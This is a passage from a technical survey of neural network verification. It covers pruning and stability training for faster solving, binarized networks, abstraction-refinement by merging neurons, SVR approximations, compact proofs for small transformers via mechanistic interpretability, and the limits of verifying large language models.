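In *Verification of Neural Networks* (2020), Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues trained perceptrons on images of digits and clothing, then removed either whole neurons or individual weights. To remove neurons, they added a training penalty that pushes each neuron's scaling factor towards zero, deleted the neurons with the smallest factors, and retrained the rest. To remove weights, they set the smallest ones to zero.

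They gave three complete verifiers ten minutes per query, with each pixel free to change by up to 0.1. These are the results for digits:

| Network | Hidden neurons | Weights | Accuracy | Marabou, of 19 | MIPVerify, of 20 | ERAN, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unpruned | 112 | 52,896 | 98.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small, 90% of weights removed | 112 | 5,290 | 98.2% | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Small, half the neurons removed | 55 | 27,804 | 97.5% | 5 | 15 | 17 |
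| Small, three quarters removed | 27 | 9,624 | 95.1% | 18 | 16 | 20 |
| Large, unpruned | 224 | 110,912 | 98.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large, half the neurons removed | 111 | 48,514 | 98.4% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large, four fifths removed | 44 | 19,256 | 96.3% | 18 | 14 | 19 |

Removing neurons helped more than removing weights because each neuron can add a case split, while removing a weight only saves some arithmetic. Weight pruning helped more when ERAN computed bounds without splitting. It cut ERAN's time on the small digit network from 2.1 seconds to 0.2, compared with 0.4 for neuron pruning.

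The penalty alone produced much of the improvement. With the strongest penalty and all 112 neurons in place, ERAN settled all 20 queries. Many neurons then had incoming or outgoing weights that were all zero, so the solver could drop them.

Pruning helped mainly by shrinking the networks to a size these tools could already handle. The large network became manageable only once it had fewer neurons than the small one started with. Guidotti and colleagues did not test small networks trained from scratch, which might do as well. Their counts also include counterexamples, and they had chosen some images because an attack already succeeded on them. The strongest neuron pruning lowered the small digit network's score on a separate measure of resistance to that attack from 0.32 to 0.17.

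Sparse weights also caused numerical problems. On some pruned networks, Marabou immediately returned "unsatisfiable" and MIPVerify returned values that were not numbers. The researchers counted these runs as timeouts.

### Training for stability and for provable bounds

Instead of deleting neurons, training can discourage them from switching. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, computed a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron's input during training and added the penalty

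−tanh(1 + u·l).

If the neuron can switch, l is negative and u is positive, so their product is negative. With l = −2 and u = 2, the penalty is close to 1. With l = 1 and u = 3, the neuron is always on and the penalty is close to −1. The penalty is a smooth function, so training can reduce it gradually.

Simpler measures came first. The table shows what happened on digit images, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, as they added one measure after another:

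| Measure added | Test accuracy | Images proved robust | Mean solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attacked images only | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| Penalty on large weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| Setting tiny weights to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 s |
| Replacing ReLUs that rarely switch | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| Stability penalty | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.49 s |

The first row comes from 100 images with a one-hour limit per image, and the others from 10,000 images with a two-minute limit per image. Even with this difference, solving time fell by a factor of several thousand, while accuracy dropped by half a percentage point. Most of the speedup came from the penalty on large weights, a standard technique that is not specific to verification.

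The stability penalty worked less well on colour photographs. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, it raised the share of images proved robust from 7 to 20 per cent, but accuracy fell from 51 to 40 per cent and the share of images that withstood a strong attack fell from 31 to 27 per cent. The network had therefore probably become less robust, although the solver could prove robustness for a larger share of the images on which the network was still robust.

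Certified training uses the bounds more directly. It computes a bound on the worst output anywhere in the box and changes the weights to improve that bound, whereas ordinary robust training looks for a bad input near each training example and trains the network to handle it. If the two-neuron network had to satisfy y ≤ 1.2, training would keep changing the weights even though the true maximum is already 1, because interval arithmetic only proves y ≤ 2. The network therefore loses accuracy partly because the bound is loose.

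Xiao and colleagues list results from three groups that trained against bounds. For digits with small changes, all the methods proved between 94 and 97 per cent of images robust. For photographs with changes of about 8/255, the best certified training gave 54 per cent accuracy and provable robustness on 35 per cent of images, well ahead of the stability penalty. Those figures date from 2018, but lower accuracy is still the main drawback, as it was for Kaulen's robust classifiers in the competition.

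### Binarized networks

A binarized network restricts weights and activations to −1 and 1, so each neuron only counts. Take a neuron that outputs 1 if x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 0. It does so when at least two of the statements "x₁ = 1", "x₂ = −1" and "x₃ = 1" are true. With true/false variables, this is

(x₁ and not x₂) or (x₁ and x₃) or (not x₂ and x₃).

Listing the combinations becomes impossible for neurons with many inputs, so the encoder builds a counting circuit instead. For a neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, a simple circuit needs about 5,000 extra variables. A SAT solver can then work on the whole network without any arithmetic. Because the network never rounds, the answer also holds for the deployed program.

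The search can still take exponential time, and a neuron that outputs only −1 or 1 passes on much less information than a ReLU. Binarization also does not guarantee easy proofs, since some properties of the competition's traffic-sign networks went unproved. The competition's tools rely mostly on linear relaxations, which fit a sudden step poorly, so a SAT solver might have done better.

### Merging neurons

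A verifier can also shrink the network just for the check and leave the original in use. For a property of the form y ≤ c, it builds a smaller network whose output is never below the original's. If the smaller network's output never exceeds c, neither does the original's.

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, first label each neuron by whether raising its value raises or lowers the output. They split a neuron that does both into two copies, one for each effect, which at most doubles the network. Two neurons in the same layer that both raise the output can then merge into one. The merged neuron takes the larger of the two incoming weights from each source, the larger constant, and the sum of the outgoing weights. Because its inputs are never negative, its value is at least as large as that of either neuron it replaces. Two neurons that lower the output merge the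 same way, except that the merged neuron takes the smaller incoming weights and the smaller constant.

In the two-neuron network, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) merge into ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with an outgoing weight of 2. The merged network's output is at most 4, which proves y ≤ 4.5 using a single neuron. This bound is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5, and the solver returns a spurious counterexample at (1, 1), where the merged network outputs 4 but the original outputs 1.

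Another way to remove a neuron is to freeze it at its upper bound. Replacing h₁ with 1 gives y ≤ 1 + h₂ ≤ 2, which proves that y stays below the limit of 2.5. For a limit of 1.2, neither simplification is tight enough, and the verifier has to restore both neurons. In a larger network, refinement restores neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one whose restoration lowers the output most at the spurious counterexample. It must also respect the order of the earlier changes, or the smaller network's output could stop being an upper bound on the original's.

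Liu and colleagues report time savings of up to 86 per cent with Marabou and up to 78 per cent with Planet. Their tool was 12 to 27 times faster than a 2020 abstraction method by Elboher and colleagues. The savings are best cases, and the speedup is measured against only one slower method. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) describes a method that removes connections instead of merging neurons and saves 15.7 per cent of the time on average.

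A related method keeps every neuron but describes only some of them exactly. Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella tested this in *pyNeVer* with nine queries about the aircraft networks. Relaxing every ReLU proved none of the nine properties, while splitting on every open ReLU proved all of them in 1,422 seconds. Splitting on at most one neuron per layer proved seven, and all nine runs together took 148 seconds.

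Demarchi and Guidotti (2022), in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, used the counterexample to choose which neurons to refine, ranking them by relaxation error and by influence at the counterexample. Their experiments showed no gain over their earlier algorithm.

### Smaller support vector regressors

For a Gaussian SVR, the aim is to have fewer exponentials. An engineer can widen the tube, or choose, say, 50 centres in advance and fit only their weights.

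Random features replace the exponentials altogether. The Gaussian kernel equals an average of cosines,

exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) = average of cos(ω·(x − xᵢ)),

where the components of ω follow a normal distribution with variance 2γ. The engineer draws D random vectors ωⱼ and averages over those only. Because cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, the training points can be absorbed into constants, which leaves

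g(x) = Σⱼ [aⱼ cos(ωⱼ·x) + bⱼ sin(ωⱼ·x)] + b.

With D = 100, the formula has 200 terms, regardless of the number of support vectors. The controller for the prosthetic hand had this form.

A proof about the approximation g applies to the original f only if a limit η on their difference has also been proved. If |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ η throughout the input region, then g ≤ c − η implies f ≤ c. For SVRs, simple limits are far too loose. With γ = 1, moving a support vector of weight 1 by a distance of 0.01 changes its term by at most 0.0086. If all 3,200 support vectors of the earlier example move that far, the output is only guaranteed to change by at most 27, although outputs lie between 0 and 1. The errors mostly cancel in practice, but proving this requires bounding a function that still contains all 3,200 exponentials.

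Random features have the same problem. With D = 1,000, the typical error in a single kernel value is at most about 0.02, but this is a statistical estimate for one pair of points and doesn't bound the error over a region. It makes more sense to deploy g itself, test its accuracy and verify it directly. Nobody appears to have measured how much solver time this saves for SVRs. Since MathSAT had trouble with 32 sigmoids, a plain encoding would probably be practical only with very few terms.

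### Compact proofs from a transformer's mechanism

Understanding how a model works may make it possible to shorten a proof without changing the model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on transformers trained to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, here the four numbers, and its attention mechanism sets how much each token contributes to the result. These transformers had one attention layer and, based on their stated dimensions, about 8,300 parameters.

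The property was a lower limit on accuracy over all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. Running the model on every sequence can establish this limit, but the number of runs grows exponentially with sequence length.

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithm a network has learned, suggested a shorter way. The model attends to each number about 3.4 times as much as to the next smaller one, and it copies the numbers it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

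Because attention produces a weighted average, the proof needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, if the model answers 40 for both [5, 5, 40, 12] and [20, 20, 40, 12], it also answers 40 for [5, 20, 40, 12]. This leaves fewer than 200,000 cases, and the program can reuse most of the calculations between them.

Shorter proofs avoid checking even these triples. They bound parts of the model separately, over pairs of numbers, and add the worst cases. The table shows the average over 151 trained models:

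| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs, without regrouping the sums | about 2 million | 34.9% |
| Pairs, with two matrices simplified | about 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder error limit | about 4 million | 0.0003% |

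Regrouping works like the tangent lines for two Gaussian kernels. Suppose the proof needs the minimum of 10y + (−10y + z), with y between 0 and 1 and z between 0 and 0.1. Minimising the two parts separately gives 0 and −10, so the lower bound is −10. Moving the −10y into the first part cancels the y terms and raises the bound to 0, the true minimum. This regrouping looks worthwhile only to someone who knows that the second part depends mostly on y.

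*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the trade-off between a tight bound and a short proof as inherent in the method. Experiments by Gross and colleagues suggest that a better explanation makes this trade-off less severe. In one simplification, they replaced the matrix behind the attention scores with its largest component, and the proved accuracy was higher in models where that component was more dominant.

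The trouble comes from what the explanation leaves out. The largest component of that matrix was about 620 times the size of the next, so the leftover was small. But the matrix is a product of several others, and when the researchers simplified each of those separately, they had to assume in the proof that all the leftovers combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error limit was orders of magnitude above the real error and made the accuracy bound worthless. For example, 10,000 random errors of 0.001 with mixed signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to use the worst case of 10 unless there is a known reason for the errors to cancel.

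*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to generate such proofs automatically, because writing one by hand for each model and task had been the main bottleneck. It uses a crosscoder, a network trained to reconstruct the activations of many layers from one shared list of features. The error limit gets worse with more layers. If a layer can magnify differences by a factor K, the limit after it is K times the previous limit plus the layer's own error. With K = 3 and an error of 0.01 at each of four layers, the limit grows from 0.01 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.40.

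On a small story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gave informative bounds for single layers but none for the full model. Part of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. A training penalty, which changes the explanation but not the language model, raised the strongest feature's average share from 30 to 80 per cent and increased reconstruction error by about 20 per cent.

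### How large a transformer anyone has verified

Network sizes can be compared meaningfully only if the property being verified is also considered. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition have up to 76,000 parameters, and their robustness proofs cover the whole network but only tiny regions of the input space.

Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, proved a broader property of a single-layer transformer with the usual components of a language model, including normalisation and a ReLU layer. Their algorithm can show that a fixed piece of text "overwhelms" the model, so that its output stays the same whatever text follows, up to a stated length. This property is a failure to respond to the later text, which is rarely what a user wants.

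For language models of familiar size, proofs cover only parts of the model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the networks that researchers use as interpretable stand-ins for a model's layers. A stand-in has neurons with human-readable labels, such as "pathogen", and is useful only if it computes nearly the same thing as the layer. For a given sentence, Ladner and Althoff bounded the largest difference between the stand-in and the layer when synonyms may replace the sentence's words. Most of the results are for GPT-2, whose smallest version has about 124 million parameters, but they also verified stand-ins for Llama 3.2 1B.

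The differences were large, especially in later layers, and attacks confirmed that loose bounds were not the only cause. Training a stand-in for one GPT-2 layer against computed bounds cut the verified difference by about 90 per cent. Even then, only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20.

These proofs also do not extend back to the input text. Verifiers cannot yet propagate the set of permitted sentences through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff ran sample sentences, collected the activations at each layer and verified the region they span. Another permitted sentence could produce activations outside that region. They propose to verify the model block by block, checking that everything one block can output lies in the region verified for the next. For one layer of GPT-2, the verified region is still about five times too small.

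In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) also study internal behaviour. They certify statements about attention over a neighbourhood of inputs, for instance that the same tokens remain the most attended.

Large open-weight language models have up to about a trillion parameters, about 13 million times as many as the largest vision transformer in the competition. The difference in properties matters at least as much, because proving that a layer behaves similarly to its stand-in for inputs close to one sentence doesn't limit what the model can write.

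### Nobody can write the output condition

More computing power would not help a solver prove a property that is false. Ladner and Althoff paraphrased text by replacing a single word with a synonym, and GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21 per cent of these paraphrases. A perfect verifier would return these cases as counterexamples to robustness, but they need not be mistakes, since both continuations may be good English.

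The output condition for finding the largest of four numbers fits on one line, but nobody knows how to write one for a summary. It would have to state, in terms of token numbers, that the text is accurate and leaves out nothing important. Researchers therefore prove substitute properties. Local robustness assumes that the answer at the central input is right and that nearby inputs should get the same answer. Agreement with a reference model requires a trustworthy reference, such as the lookup table behind the aircraft networks. A second network could check the outputs, but if it misses some kind of harm, a valid proof will cover outputs that contain it.

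A substitute can also pass a test of whether its features stay stable while revealing nothing about the model. Ladner and Althoff describe one with the same harmless features active for every input, which would pass any such test. They therefore also require the substitute to match the layer's computation.

The input condition is also hard to write. To represent synonyms, researchers take the numerical codes of a word and its synonyms and use the smallest convex region that contains them. Most points in this region don't correspond to any word, and the input set leaves out sentences rephrased with a different word order.

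Engineers can specify limits on what software may do with a model's output. For example, ordinary code in a payment program can refuse any transfer above 100 euros, whatever the model outputs. No such check on the output is known for a rule such as "do not help anyone build a weapon".

### Whether full-scale verification is attainable

Gross and colleagues present formally verified proofs as one way to make powerful AI systems safe. They cite *Towards guaranteed safe AI*, a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues for quantitative safety guarantees. The proposal combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that checks the system against both. The guarantee may be a probability, for instance that harm occurs in at most one case in a million if the world model is right.

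One argument for this approach is that a large model could design a controller with a few hundred neurons, together with a safety certificate of the kind that competition tools already check, so nobody would have to analyse the large model's trillion parameters. Engineers can also reject any trained model that is hard to verify, an option that the hardness theorems don't take into account. The gains from stability training show how much this can matter. Ladner and Althoff consider extending their per-layer proofs to further stand-ins mainly an engineering task.

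The objections concern the proposal's world model, specifications and verifier. A guarantee is only as reliable as its world model, and even the drone benchmark replaces the equations of motion with an approximate network. No comparable equations exist for how people react to advice. Most of what language models do has no specification. The verifier can handle a small controller, but the original question was often about the large model itself, where unexplained errors accumulate with every layer.

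Better engineering may not solve that last problem. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why random errors cancel, in which case no short proof can rely on the cancellation. They suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case. Such estimates might scale to larger models, but they would not rule out the rare inputs that an attacker looks for.
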